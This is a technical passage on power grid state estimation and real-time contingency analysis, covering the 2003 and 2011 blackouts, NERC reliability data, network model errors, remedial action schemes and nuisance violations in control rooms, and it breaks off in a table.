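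The forgotten trigger hid the second missing status. If the estimator had been running every five minutes, it would probably have failed soon after 14:02. Staff took about 50 minutes to solve the problem after finding it at 14:40. At the same pace, they would have solved it by about 15:00, shortly before FirstEnergy's first major line tripped at 15:05. MISO's estimator could then have given RTCA a valid state just as dangerous contingencies began to appear.

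FirstEnergy's alarms had failed, but its energy management system kept sending accurate measurements to MISO, so its data would not have prevented MISO's state estimator from solving. The task force's simulations found that losing the Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant effect on power flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's system. The outage contributed to the blackout only by stopping MISO's estimator. Because the estimator solved for the whole region at once, a wrong line status in southern Ohio left MISO without results for Cleveland.

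The 20 minutes after 15:09 are the most relevant to trust. The estimator's failure was evidence that Stuart–Atlanta was out, because the measured flows did not match a network that included it. The engineer interpreted this correctly, but the operator's mistaken belief prevailed until he called PJM. Because MISO regarded the estimator as unfinished, a software fault may have seemed more likely than a lost line. Earlier confirmation of the outage might have given the operators a contingency result at about 15:20, before the second FirstEnergy line tripped at 15:32. The task force concluded that by 15:46 only cutting at least 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late.

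### A failure without a known cause, and how often tools fail

MISO's staff eventually found both missing statuses. NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide*, from March 2015, describes a later failure at a utility in the northeast, which never found the cause. The utility's state estimator failed to solve for 37 minutes, which made RTCA unavailable. If the estimator ran every five minutes, about seven runs in a row would have failed.

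The operators still had SCADA and could control equipment and shed load if necessary. Their reliability coordinator kept receiving data, its own estimator kept solving, and its RTCA still covered the area, which the utility confirmed with the coordinator during the event. Relying on the coordinator's RTCA is one of several possible substitutes when a utility's own tool is out.

Support staff could not analyse the failure because the estimator was not periodically saving its cases (the measurements and model data used in each run). The utility set up automatic archiving, wrote a troubleshooting guide for operators and gave them refresher training. It also reviewed the estimator's solution settings with its coordinator and neighbours. NERC advised others to save every case that fails to converge and to review recent failures in training.

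Saved cases help engineers repair the state estimator and help operators trust it. Without them, an engineer cannot tell an operator whether a bad measurement, a wrong line status or an unsuitable setting caused the failure, or whether it could happen again, so the operator knows only that the tool sometimes stops.

According to Vinnakota and Nuthalapati, support teams often try to keep estimator downtime below 20 minutes because a longer outage would create a compliance problem with NERC. Bose adds in the foreword that the estimation algorithm makes up less than 10% of the software, and the rest can fail even when the mathematics works.

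North American utilities reported 10 losses of the state estimator or RTCA in 2024, up from six in 2023, according to NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025). These were among 42 reported failures of energy management systems, up from 33 the year before. Another 27 involved a complete loss of the ability to monitor or control the grid. None of the 42 caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load.

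NERC identifies external modelling as the main contributor to the estimator and RTCA losses. Many utilities have added more of their neighbours' equipment to their models to see the effect of outages beyond their own borders. This also brings in more inaccurate data points, topology errors and communication faults. NERC urges utilities to tell their neighbours well in advance when they add or remove equipment. MISO's estimator similarly depended on the status of a line in another territory. However, the rise from six to 10 is small enough to be chance and does not establish that wider models are making estimators less dependable.

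NERC's duration figures cover all energy management functions, not only the estimator and RTCA. Between 2020 and 2024 the average outage lasted 77 minutes, and NERC calculates that the systems were available 99.992% of the time, which is equivalent to about 42 minutes of outage per system per year. Software problems, which include modelling errors and corrupted databases as well as programming faults, were the leading cause over the five years, followed by communications and maintenance. Failures at outside communication providers accounted for only 13 of 231 events.

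Operators' experience could be considerably worse than 99.992% availability implies. The 231 events each lasted more than 30 minutes, so they exclude runs that fail and recover within ten minutes. They also exclude solutions that converge on the wrong network, because the system remains available throughout. Operators could therefore have good reasons to distrust the results even at a utility with perfect availability.

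Reporting practice also affects the counts. According to NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations 2018 2020*, utilities voluntarily reported 521 energy management events between October 2013 and April 2019. That is about 93 a year, twice the rate in 2020–2024, when there were 231 events. Systems may have become more reliable, but changes in what utilities report, or in which events NERC counts, could explain part of the fall.

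In a newer edition of its annual review, released in June 2026, NERC found that the North American grid performed reliably in 2025 while operating conditions became more complex, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). NERC also called for the industry to get better at anticipating and modeling emerging risks.

### Unsolved contingencies

The state estimator can work normally while RTCA fails on a single contingency. The cause can be either a real risk of voltage collapse or a modelling error.

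A simple circuit shows how. A source holds its voltage at *E* and supplies a load through a line of reactance *X*. If the load draws only real power, the most that the line can deliver is

Pmax = E² / 2X

Above that limit, no voltage at the load satisfies the equations, so the calculation cannot converge. On a real grid, the voltage would collapse.

Suppose two lines supply a load of 600 MW. Each has a reactance of 0.05 per unit (a fraction of a standard base, here 100 MVA). With *E* at 1, either line alone could deliver up to 1,000 MW. If the first line trips, the voltage at the load settles at about 95% of nominal, which may need correction but is far from collapse.

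If someone has entered the second line's reactance as 0.10, the model's limit after the same trip is only 500 MW. RTCA cannot solve the case, so the operator sees an unsolved contingency for an event the grid would survive.

The error might be hard to see from the voltage while both lines are in service, because the model would put the voltage at the load at about 98% of nominal, when the true figure is about 99%. Flow meters would provide a better clue. With the wrong reactance, the model would show the lines carrying 400 MW and 200 MW, but each really carries 300 MW. The estimator would have large residuals on both lines, and an engineer investigating the unsolved contingency could start there.

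Operators can also judge roughly whether voltage collapse is plausible by using a rule of thumb reported by Anderson and colleagues. Under this rule, a 500-kilovolt line may be approaching collapse when it carries 500 MW over 500 miles. The thresholds are 300 MW over 300 miles at 345 kilovolts, 200 MW over 200 miles at 230 kilovolts and 100 MW over 100 miles at 115 kilovolts. If the system is well below these levels and voltages are healthy, a modelling error becomes more likely. The rule does not replace a full voltage stability study.

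For such a study, an engineer removes the line from a saved case and raises the load in steps, watching the voltage. In the model with the wrong reactance, the voltage at the load would be 89% of nominal at 400 MW, 85% at 450 MW and 77% at 490 MW, with no solution above 500 MW. The voltage falls faster as the load rises, which is evidence that the modelled network has a real limit. If the calculation instead failed at a light load with normal voltages, the engineer would suspect a bad starting point or a fault in the data.

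A convincing curve does not prove that the grid would collapse, because the calculation uses the same wrong reactance. The engineer still has to compare the model with equipment records, meter readings or another organisation's results. If the reliability coordinator's RTCA solves the contingency, the transmission operator's model is more likely to be the source of the problem, unless the line's owner gave both organisations the same incorrect data.

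Engineers can sometimes use transient stability analysis, which simulates the seconds after a loss of equipment, to solve contingencies that cause false alarms in RTCA. Anderson and colleagues note that these tools are far less common because they are complex, need accurate dynamic models and often need high-performance computers.

The engineer has a short deadline for resolving a predicted collapse and so needs quick checks. Comparing the failed case with the last one that solved is often a good start. A line switched out between the two runs may have brought the grid close to a real limit, whereas a model update with no change in flows would point to an error in the new data.

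## The network model and what it shows of neighbouring systems

A network model has high fidelity if the flows and voltages calculated from it match those on the real grid, both now and after a contingency. A model can do well on the present and badly on the contingency, for which there are no measurements to fit. Each part of the model can also be wrong in its own way:

| Part of the model | Typical error | Effect on the results |
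|---|---|---|
| Impedances | A reactance entered at twice its true value | Large estimator residuals and wrong post-contingency flows |
| Ratings | An old limit left in place after an equipment change | Correct flows, but a false violation or a missed one |
| Connections | A new line missing from the model | Measured flows that the estimator cannot explain |
| Switch status | An open switch modelled as closed | Calculated power on a line that carries none |
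| Load and generation | Rooftop solar hidden inside a demand figure | Correct flows now, wrong flows after a disturbance |
| External equivalent | A neighbour's line left out or merged with others | Outages next door that RTCA cannot test |

Rating errors are especially hard for software to find. The estimator's equations do not include ratings, so a wrong rating produces no residual, however many meters surround the line. Ratings also change easily, because the component with the lowest rating sets the limit for the whole line. Draft guidance in NERC's *Agenda Reliability and Security Technical Committee* (2024) lists conductors, switches, breakers, current transformers, relay settings and wave traps, which are filters for signals sent along the line. A crew that replaces one switch may change the line's rating without changing any flow.

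### How a model falls out of date

Utilities usually release new models in batches. Whitely and colleagues found that a new version generally went into service every two to three months. Equipment that starts operating just after a release could be missing from the model for that whole period, and if start dates are random, the average wait would be four to six weeks.

In 2013 the California Independent System Operator prevented this gap by letting no one energise a facility until its model, typically updated once a quarter, included it. Another large organisation had a similar requirement but made an exception. Its staff had held back a project because the model did not yet include it and the update cycle took several months. The power-purchase agreement set large fines for delay, so managers let the project start, though they had no comparable figure for the cost of weeks of unreliable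 contingency results. Real-time analysis that relied on an up-to-date model was then wrong until the update arrived.

Many updates are late because nobody passes on the information. Interviewees told Whitely and colleagues that planning and construction procedures often had no step for updating the real-time model. Construction and protection staff focused on the schedule and left telemetry and model data until late in the project. Neighbouring utilities sometimes learned of a change only after it had taken effect.

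Different departments may also keep separate models of the same grid. An ERCOT model engineer warned in EPRI Journal (2016), the magazine of an electricity research institute, that staff could waste time and money on a problem that does not exist. The alternative is "data-chasing", working out whether a discrepancy comes from the model, an assumption about the grid or the software. The institute has been developing a single master store that would supply every department's model. This would stop the models from disagreeing, but any error in the master store would reach all of them.

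The model treats any switch without telemetry as "closed" by default until staff correct it by hand, so switch status can go out of date within minutes. Staff depend on outage notices for much of this information, including the status of switches in neighbouring systems. The standard in force in 2013 required one day's notice, though most organisations gave three to seven days and the Northwest Power Pool gave 45. Even a timely notice could be hard to use, because companies had different names for the same equipment. In one case, operators worked until 4 a.m. to interpret the details of an outage due to begin at 6 a.m. Interviewees described many "near misses" from such confusion.

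### Stand-ins for the grid next door

A utility's lines are part of a much larger grid, and its model has to represent the rest of that grid in some form. *External Data Exchange Issues for State Estimation in Power Systems* (2012), a Washington State University dissertation, traces the largest errors in real-time models to this external part, which each reliability coordinator models differently.

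The crudest stand-in for a neighbouring system is a pseudo-generator, a fictitious generator at the far end of a tie line, where the model stops. It supplies or absorbs whatever power the meter shows, which reproduces present flows exactly. A real outage would change the flow on the tie line, but the pseudo-generator's output stays the same.

Suppose a large utility sends 1,000 MW from east to west over its own lines, A and B, and some of the power takes a third route through a smaller utility, which has two identical transformers in parallel. If flow is proportional to angle difference and the inverse of reactance is 6 for line A, 3 for line B and 1 for the third route, the three routes carry 600, 300 and 100 MW, and each transformer carries 50 MW. Together, the transformers account for half the reactance of the third route, and each has a limit of 80 MW.

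If one transformer trips, the reactance of the third route rises by half and some power moves to lines A and B. The inverse of reactance falls to 0.667, and the remaining transformer carries

1,000 × 0.667 / (6 + 3 + 0.667) = 69 MW

which is within its limit. With pseudo-generators, the tie lines still carry 100 MW in the simulation, so RTCA shows the remaining transformer at 125% of its limit. If line A trips instead, the third route takes a quarter of the power, or 250 MW, and each transformer carries 156% of its limit. RTCA gives no warning because line A is not in the smaller utility's model. The operator gets a false alarm about a loss at home and silence about a dangerous loss next door.

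An external equivalent based on the neighbour's real network does better. Engineers write the flow equations for the whole grid and eliminate the stations they do not want to keep. Let *K* be the block of inverse reactances among the boundary stations, *M* the block among the external stations and *L* the block that links the two. The equivalent network among the boundary stations is

K − L M⁻¹ Lᵀ

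and the same elimination moves the external load and generation to the boundary. In the example, lines A and B simply merge into one branch with a value of 9. The results for each transformer still in service are:

| Event | Real grid (MW) | Pseudo-generators (MW) | Equivalent branch (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Loss of one transformer | 69 | 100 | 69 |
| Loss of line A | 125 | Not tested | Not tested |
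| Loss of one transformer when line A is already out | 182 | 250 | 172 |

In the last row, the equivalent is out of date because line A is out of service and nobody has rebuilt the branch. The software has scaled up the external power to match the measured 250 MW on the tie lines. The result is about 5% too low, still far better than the result from the pseudo-generators. To test the loss of line A itself, the smaller utility needs that line in its model, with live data on its status and flow.

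### What Imperial Irrigation District could not see

On 8 September 2011, IID's contingency model had pseudo-generators at the ends of its tie lines, and IID could see only one or two stations beyond its borders. It could see nothing of Arizona Public Service's system except the tie line between them, so it did not learn in real time that the Hassayampa–North Gila line had tripped.

The line was carrying 1,391 MW. About 77% of that power moved to a group of lines that enter the San Diego area from the north, where the flow rose from 1,293 to 2,362 MW. The other 23% or so crossed the systems of IID and the Western Area Power Administration. The official investigators found that about 12% of the lost line's flow moved onto IID's 230/92-kilovolt transformers:

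0.12 × 1,391 = 167 MW

The transformer readings are consistent with this. The load on each of the two Coachella Valley transformers rose from about 83% to 130% of its 150 MVA rating, an increase of about 70 MVA, or 141 MVA for the pair. Treating megawatts and MVA as equal leaves about 26 MVA for the third transformer, at Ramon.

Each Coachella Valley transformer therefore picked up about 5.1% of the flow on the lost line. With that factor and a live reading of the line's flow, IID could have estimated the result in advance:

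124.5 + 0.051 × 1,391 = 195 MVA

That is above the relay setting of 190.5 MVA. From the same starting load, any flow above about 1,300 MW on the Arizona line would have put the transformers at risk, although the line's limit was 1,800 MW. Arizona's operators could therefore keep the line well within its limit when losing it would endanger IID.

An out-of-date flow could have hidden the danger even in a model with the right connections. For its next-day study, IID represented its neighbours with a summer planning case in which the line carried 1,118 MW. With that figure, the same calculation gives 181 MVA, which is above the emergency rating but below the relay setting. This result accounts only for the error in the line's flow. The planning case had other errors, including more than 1,000 MW of generation that was not available in the area that day.

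Part of the missing generation was units in Mexico, totalling more than 600 MW, that were out for maintenance. They connected to a substation that IID partly owned. The California operator had listed the outage on its public website, but IID did not know about it. The reliability coordinator collected outage notices in a system where each utility could submit its own notices but not read the others'. The investigators calculated that an extra 600 MW at that substation, with an equal cut in Arizona, would have kept the Coachella Valley transformers at about 111% after the line tripped.

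The neighbours knew just as little about IID. The California operator could not see that the transformers had tripped. The reliability coordinator's operator noticed, but he was concentrating on when the Arizona line would return. Better data would not have helped much at that point, but it could have helped the day before. When the coordinator later reran its next-day study with the actual power transfers between areas, the study predicted that losing the line would load the transformers past their tripping point. The original study had missed the danger because its forecast of transfers was not good enough, even though the network model was.

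Utilities had commercial and legal reasons to withhold data. When the investigators finished their report, fewer than 30 of about 100 organisations in the West had signed a common data-sharing agreement. Whitely and colleagues later heard that some organisations feared others would use their data against them in disputes or to manipulate markets. Some refused requests outright or demanded a justification for every data point.

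More outside data also creates more ways for the estimator to fail. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a utility that exchanged data with other control centres through two groups of servers. Contradictory information from the two groups stopped its state estimator and therefore RTCA, though SCADA kept working. The utility asked its reliability coordinator to monitor contingencies and fell back on line outage distribution factors for its own assessment.

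### Solar, batteries and data centres

Much new generation connects to local distribution networks, where transmission operators cannot measure it directly. Suppose customers below a substation use 100 MW while their solar panels produce 40 MW. The substation meter reads 60 MW, and a state estimator that treats this as load gets the present flow right. If a transmission fault then disconnects half the panels, the substation draws 80 MW. RTCA would still use 60 MW unless the model represented the solar separately.

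A NERC working group on distributed resources proposed explicitly including them in the definition of a Real-time Assessment. According to the 2024 committee papers, the group did not object to using the net flow at the substation, but wanted the model behind it to separate demand from generation. It also warned that operators might count solar twice in next-day studies, once as lower demand and again as generation. The proposal drew 33 distinct comments from 11 organisations. Some commenters argued that assessments already covered load, and others that nobody had the data or a duty to provide it. The group shelved the proposal in 2024.

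The group had mostly worked on planning, but in a later paper, included in the file of an August 2025 industry meeting, NERC reports that concerns about distributed resources may be more common in operations, and that members had consulted transmission and distribution operators. NERC's *Transmission and Distribution Collaboration Strategies* adds the problem of aggregators, companies that pool many small resources and offer them to electricity markets. Aggregators can change the output of many sites together, so transmission operators need to monitor their effects in real time. The working group has produced twelve white papers, one technical reference and six guidelines, according to Henry's *DERs in the ERCOT Interconnection*, but control rooms still need someone to supply the data.

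Large solar farms and batteries connect to the transmission grid through electronic inverters, and their models have a different weakness. A NERC report of April 2025 found that some generator models in planning studies did not match how the equipment behaved, according to *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* from MRO, one of NERC's regional bodies. Owners had not always checked the models against commissioning tests or disturbances, and some relied mainly on manufacturers or consultants. MRO's *Risk 5 Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling* describes two revised standards that reached their final stages in October 2025, one on verifying generator models and one requiring checks of the whole system model against real disturbances. These changes affect RTCA mainly through the stability limits that engineers calculate in advance.

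Data centres pose a similar problem on the demand side. The estimator can measure what a data centre draws now, but RTCA also needs data on whether the centre would switch to backup power during a voltage dip. In 2024 a NERC group was refining its data-centre models and reviewing answers to a questionnaire. A new task force on large loads planned white papers for 2025 and a guideline for mid-2026 that might cover real-time monitoring.

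### Checking predictions against events

Whitely and colleagues recommend scoring RTCA on the contingencies that actually occur. Measures include whether the program correctly identified the contingency and how accurately it predicted the result. They praise companies that turned the results of their analytical tools into scorecards, but report no scores.

Staff could score RTCA's predictions by saving the last run before a line trips, waiting for flows to settle, and comparing the predicted loadings with the meters. A useful score would record missed overloads separately from false ones, because an average could hide both. Trips are rare, however, and storms and trees cause far more of them on some equipment than on the rest. Planned outages could supply many more tests. When a crew switches out a line, the operator can compare the new flows with what RTCA predicted just beforehand for the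 loss of that line.

Estimator residuals provide a more frequent check on the present state. Chen, Sarma and colleagues (2010) describe how ERCOT's engineers use several tools to trace topology and parameter errors from the estimator's results. These tools can catch a wrong impedance but not a wrong rating, for the reason given earlier.

The formal requirements mostly concern planning models. NERC's *Reliability Standard MOD-033-1* requires planners to compare their power flow model with actual system behaviour at least once every 24 months, and allows them to use a state estimator case for this. The comparison is weaker if both models contain an impedance from the same faulty record. NERC's *Case Quality Metric Assessment* (2023) measures whether the data in planning cases are reasonable, so a plausible but wrong value can pass.

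NERC's *Power System Model Validation* (2010) recommends validating the model of the whole system first. Engineers compare the model's output with measurements and use the differences to decide which component models to recheck. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that the Bonneville Power Administration's models could not predict the voltage changes that led to the western blackout of 1996, as the agency found afterward. The region then required performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years.

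The 2011 investigators ran a similar test. Their simulation closely matched the event until an automatic scheme cut San Diego's northern supply. From that point the standard model showed San Diego and Baja California surviving as an island, but both had collapsed. The match improved after the investigators added details from the event, including about 1,000 MW of San Diego generation that had tripped. The test shows that a model can reproduce the early stages of a blackout and still get the outcome wrong, but it does not measure the accuracy of RTCA, because it used dynamic models, which follow the seconds after a disturbance.

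### Do wrong models cause mistrust?

Whitely and colleagues state that inaccurate models make operators mistrust both the models' results and the other tools that depend on them. They say this while explaining why models matter, before reporting the interviews. The interviews support the claim only indirectly, through operators' and managers' comments on their own doubts and on model upkeep.

They also cite the 2011 blackout, and say the official inquiry found a lack of accurate models and a "resulting lack of use" of the tools. The inquiry did find poor models, but none of the three utilities whose tools gave no help that afternoon has a documented case of operators abandoning a tool because its model was wrong.

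Operators' distrust could also make the network model worse. Interviewees said the two main obstacles to adopting the tools were keeping models current and getting operations staff to review and maintain them in real time. Operators who never open RTCA will not notice that the model has a switch in the wrong position, so errors accumulate and give them more reason not to use it.

Some of the organisations that commented on NERC's distributed-resources proposal said that bad modelling information is worse than none. The working group disagreed, arguing that this view, taken to its logical conclusion, would mean building no detailed model at all. Most of the group's reviewers came from planning, but it still accepted that bad data could stop the power flow calculation, leave contingencies unsolved and reduce operators' awareness of the grid. It proposed checking new data before adding it to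 the operating model.

Leaving 40 MW of solar out of the model has the same effect as entering zero, which is also wrong. But the resulting error is usually limited and local, whereas one bad entry can leave a whole region without results, as the incorrect status of the Stuart–Atlanta line did in 2003. An operator who has lived through such a failure could reasonably prefer a simpler model that always solves.

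Many utilities could test the claim about mistrust by recording when they correct the model, the estimator's residuals, and when operators open the RTCA display or act on a result. If operators used RTCA less as errors accumulated and returned to it after a correction, that would be much stronger evidence than interviews. If they ignored accurate results just as often, the number of warnings or the layout of the display would be a more likely cause.

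## Nuisance violations in contingency analysis

A nuisance violation is a reported violation that is either false or true but needs no action from the operator who sees it. Even with a perfectly accurate network model, an operator could still see post-contingency violations of the second kind, because the utility may already have a plan for the overload or the line may belong to a neighbour.

Control rooms themselves use the word "nuisance." In March 2026, RC West, the reliability coordinator that the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs for much of the western grid, revised a procedure to clarify how its operators "filter out nuisance voltage exceedances" in real-time contingency analysis. CAISO's *Notification of revised RC West operating procedures RC0130 RC0310 RC0320 and RC0410* attributes these exceedances to known quality problems in the state estimator.

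### Four kinds of nuisance

"Action" here means changing the grid or asking someone else to change it. Checking a result takes time but does not count.

| Kind | Example | Why the operator need not act |
|---|---|---|
| False | A crew replaces the switch that limited a line to 400 MVA, and the line can now carry 500 MVA. The model still has the old limit, so a predicted 430 MVA appears as 107.5% | The true loading would be 86% |
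| Covered by a plan | Losing one transformer would overload another, which could tolerate the overload for 15 minutes. Operators could start a nearby generator and clear it in 10 | The plan works after the loss |
| Someone else's to fix | A utility's RTCA shows an overload on a neighbour's line that only the neighbour's generators can relieve | The neighbour has to act |
| Repeat | A line at 98% of its limit would exceed it after any of 30 different losses, so the display has 30 rows | One remedy may clear them all |

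A wrong switch status can also produce a false violation. For example, a 34.8% overload would appear if the Cascadia model showed a working line as open. An automatic scheme missing from the model can have the same effect. Operators are right to leave the grid alone in these cases, but someone still has to correct the model. Uncertainty about which rating applies also causes trouble. RC West added a hierarchy of limits to its procedure in 2026 to settle which one is in force, according to CAISO's *Notification of revised RC West operating procedures RC0310 and RC0460*.

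Whether a plan covers an overload depends on the overload's size and how quickly operators can clear it. ISO-NE's *CROP.34007 Contingency Analysis* (2024), a control-room procedure from the New England grid operator, uses two emergency ratings. Operators must act before the contingency occurs if the predicted loading exceeds the short-time rating, or if it exceeds the lower long-time rating and they could not clear the overload within 15 minutes. The procedure also has tests for voltage, stability and normal ratings.

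New England also has a rule for overloads on distribution circuits outside the bulk grid. The shift supervisor emails the details to support engineers, and the operator does not have to tell the local control centre. This saves two operators from discussing equipment they do not manage, but low-voltage equipment sometimes affects the bulk grid. Zhang and Wangen (2016), in *Cascading Outage Prevention in the Western Interconnection*, list poor understanding of networks below 100 kilovolts among the causes of the 2011 blackout. Both worked for Peak Reliability, which was then the reliability coordinator for most of the West.

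Repeated violations are easier to handle because software can group them. New England's RTCA has one display arranged by contingency and another by overloaded component, so an operator can see that 30 rows concern the same line. Grouping can still mislead, since cutting a power station's output might relieve the line after one contingency but do little after another.

### Automatic schemes that RTCA gets wrong

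Remedial action schemes (RAS) automatically trip generation or load. They have become more common because they usually cost less than new lines or power plants and are faster to permit and build, according to WECC, the regional reliability body for the West. One scheme protects the path between northern and southern California. It trips generators in the Midway area if any two of the three 500-kilovolt Midway–Vincent lines fail, according to AESO's *Major WECC Remedial Action Schemes RAS* (2026), a list posted by Alberta's grid operator. The path cannot reach its rated capacity without the scheme.

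A simpler arrangement shows how RTCA can go wrong. Suppose a power station sends 900 MW over three identical lines, each with an emergency limit of 400 MW, and the power has no other route. If one line trips, the other two carry 450 MW each, or 112.5% of the limit. A scheme then trips 200 MW of generation, which brings each line down to 350 MW, or 87.5%. RTCA's result depends on whether the model matches the scheme:

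| Scheme on the real grid | Scheme in the model | Real loading once flows settle | RTCA result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to trip 200 MW | Missing | 87.5% | 112.5%, a false violation |
| Ready to trip 200 MW | Trips 200 MW | 87.5% | 87.5%, correct |
| Switched off | Trips 200 MW | 112.5% | 87.5%, a missed violation |
| Only 60 MW available to trip | Trips 200 MW | 105% | 87.5%, a missed violation |

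Adding the scheme to the model removes the false violation but makes RTCA depend on live data about the scheme's condition. That data was a problem in 2013, when Whitely and colleagues described RAS modelling as in its infancy. Utilities might mean different things when they reported a scheme as "armed" or "ready".

Leaving a scheme out of RTCA can also hide a violation, because tripping generation in one place changes flows elsewhere. Zhang and Wangen attribute the 2011 blackout in part to schemes missing from RTCA and to the unexpected effects of schemes that operated.

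Schemes that respond to brief voltage dips cause errors even when the model includes them. For example, a scheme might trip a generator if the voltage stays below 85% of nominal for 0.3 seconds. After a fault, the voltage falls to 80% for half a second and then settles at 96%. RTCA calculates only the 96%, so it does not simulate the trip. If the generator's output was overloading a line, RTCA reports an overload that the scheme would have relieved. If the generator was supporting the local area, RTCA can miss an overload caused by its loss. Anderson and colleagues note that operators have seen the underlying error in control rooms.

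New England runs a second contingency program alongside RTCA. RTCA shows the grid more than a minute after a loss, once generators, capacitors and transformer taps have adjusted, while the second program shows it within seconds, when only the generators have responded. The second program can therefore expose low voltages that the slower equipment would later correct. But both programs calculate steady conditions, so they could miss a half-second dip.

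After 2011, Peak Reliability added more than 250 schemes to its RTCA, partly to ensure the "correctness of RTCA reported violations". It also added 212 schemes to its SCADA overview displays and brought in 5,000 more data points about schemes, which is more than 20 for each scheme added to the displays. Any of these points could go wrong. Zhang and Wangen still listed validating the models with the schemes' owners as future work, and they don't report the number of violations before and after the change.

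### How long the list gets

If RTCA runs every five minutes, the western coordinator's 9,000 contingencies require almost 1.3 million simulations in a 12-hour shift. RC West uses that interval for all identified single contingencies and credible multiple ones, according to CAISO's *Mitigating SOL and IROL Exceedances* (2024). If one contingency in a thousand gave a false violation, each run would list nine. If the same nine persisted all shift, the operator would have nine errors to understand but would see each one 144 times.

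Simulations of 167 hourly cases from PJM's control-room software, covering a week in July 2013, give a rough idea of how many violations contingency analysis finds in practice. On average, about 66 of 8,600 contingencies in each case produced a violation, or about 48 when the smallest violations were left out. PJM's operators probably saw fewer, because the simulations included contingencies that PJM did not normally run in RTCA. The counts also don't distinguish violations that were false or needed no action.

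No control room appears to have published how many violations its operators see per shift, or what share they judge false. Claims that nuisance violations are common therefore rest on interviews, procedures and the mechanisms described above.

NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019) suggests criteria for judging RTCA, such as the number of unsolved contingencies, the solution time and the number of iterations. It includes violations among the solution information to monitor, but no measure of how many were false. A program that solved every contingency promptly could do well on these criteria even if it listed 50 false overloads.

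Some control rooms already collect part of the data. New England's software logs the contingency and the limit behind each audible alarm, but not the overloaded equipment. Staff could count alarms per shift from this log, but they would need other records to tell 30 separate problems from one line appearing 30 times. To find what share of violations are false, operators would also have to record what they concluded about each one.

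### Ways to shorten the list, and their costs

A display threshold is the simplest filter. New England shows an overload once the predicted flow passes 90% of the long-time emergency rating, which gives early warning but also lists equipment still within that rating. A higher threshold shortens the list but leaves less room for error. If the model's flows were 5% too low, as with the outdated equivalent in the earlier example, a true loading of 102% would appear as about 97%, and a display with a 98% threshold would omit it.

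Operators can also screen violations by whether a remedy would help. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 1141* (2024) has such a rule for exports from the Rio Grande Valley over direct-current ties, which link Texas to other grids. When a predicted overload approaches 98% of the emergency rating, operators activate a constraint in the dispatch software if the shift factor is at least 2%. A shift factor is the fraction of a change in power at one point that appears on the overloaded line, so at 2%, a change of 100 MW relieves the line by 2 MW. Below 2%, large and costly changes achieve little. The cutoff can still exclude useful help, since ten sources with factors of 1.5% could provide 15 MW of relief if each moved by 100 MW. If the constraint fails to clear the overload, operators take further steps, such as issuing a transmission watch.

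New England limits repeated alarms by sounding one only when a predicted flow rises past a threshold, and not again until the flow has fallen back below it. One alarm is set at 90% of the long-time rating and another at 100% of the short-time rating. A rise from 91% to 105% of the long-time rating may therefore trigger no new sound, even though a near violation has become an actual one, and the operator has to notice the change on the display.

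RC West filters nuisance voltages by cause, because its staff know where the estimator performs badly. However, a real voltage problem in one of those places could look just like the usual error. Another part of the same 2026 revision guards against dismissing serious results too easily. If RTCA or another study suggests that the grid may be insecure and operators cannot show within 15 minutes that the result is invalid, they begin mitigation, though not load shedding.

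RC West has since added an appendix of "monitor-only contingencies" to its methodology for setting limits, effective in August 2026, according to CAISO's *Notification of revised RC West operating procedures RC0460F and RC0610*. The name suggests that RTCA still simulates these contingencies but operators would not normally act on them. That would keep the results available if conditions change.

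Disabling a contingency removes its result. New England allows some severe but less likely events, such as a breaker failing to open, to stay inactive unless analysis shows they would be harmful. An operator can switch a contingency on or off with a right-click, but must then copy the change to the second program, rerun the analysis, confirm the new status, log the reason and update a shared list. Skipping the copy would leave the two programs testing different events. Without a record, the next shift could not tell whether a contingency had caused no violation or had not been tested.

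Notes explain a violation without hiding it. PowerWorld's *Contingency Analysis Results*, a manual page for grid simulation software, describes notes that users can attach to common violations. The software matches each note to violations by fields such as contingency, equipment and substation, and a blank field matches everything. A note that names a line but no contingency will therefore appear whenever any contingency overloads that line, including ones the user never considered. The fields don't include an expiry date or the size of the overload, so a note written for a 103% loading would still appear beside a 139% loading.

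### Half the lists disabled by accident

NERC's *Back Office EMS Support Tools Impact Real-Time Situational Awareness*, a lesson published in June 2018, describes a utility that discovered half of its contingency lists had been off without its operators knowing. A support engineer running an offline study had opened the display that controls the lists, but the software opened it in the live system instead. Without realising this, the engineer changed the lists that operators depended on.

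The software would have warned the engineer if someone else had held exclusive control of the live case, but nobody did. It had no alarm for a change made without that control or for a disabled list. The state estimator kept producing solutions with valid timestamps, so the system looked healthy.

The utility's operator found that results were missing only after the reliability coordinator called about a particular contingency. Staff restarted the program to restore the lists and used saved snapshots to find when the problem had begun. NERC does not say how long the problem lasted.

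This fault is hard to notice because shorter lists can look like a good result. The usual quality measures could even have improved, because a program with fewer contingencies to test should finish sooner and may leave fewer unsolved. Counting the active contingencies and raising an alarm when the count changed would have been a better check.

The utility trained its support staff and told them to keep the live case locked even after finishing their work. This prevents the same mistake only if staff remember to do it. NERC's other suggestions, which rely less on memory, include a separate test system, coloured borders that distinguish live displays from studies, and read-only access to live data for offline work. NERC also advises utilities to investigate when their results differ from the coordinator's, since a disabled tool may be the reason. NERC's regional bodies had seen similar events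 in which study or simulation tools affected the live system.

### A true violation that recurs every day

Suppose RTCA predicts on 60 hot afternoons a year that losing line A would overload line B. Each prediction is correct and stands for four hours, but nothing bad has ever happened. Operators may well regard these predictions as a nuisance.

The absence of harm is weak evidence for that view. If line A trips twice a year at random times, the expected number of trips during the overload hours is

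60 × 4 × 2 / 8,760 = 0.055 per year

or about one in 18 years. Operators would see the warning on more than 1,000 afternoons for each trip that tested it. Even if every such trip would cause a blackout, they would have about a 76% chance of going five years without one. The risk is higher if line A trips more often in hot weather.

Even if nothing has happened so far, the violation is a nuisance only if operators have a plan that would work after the loss. If they move generation every afternoon to remove the overload, the violation is useful because it calls for that action. If they have no plan and have grown used to the warning, it still calls for action.

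Even then, the answer can change from one run to the next. Give line B a long-time emergency rating of 400 MVA and a short-time rating of 460 MVA, and suppose the plan can reduce its load by 2 MVA a minute. Under New England's tests, the operator would face these choices:

| Predicted load on line B | Time to return to 400 MVA | Response |
|---|---|---|
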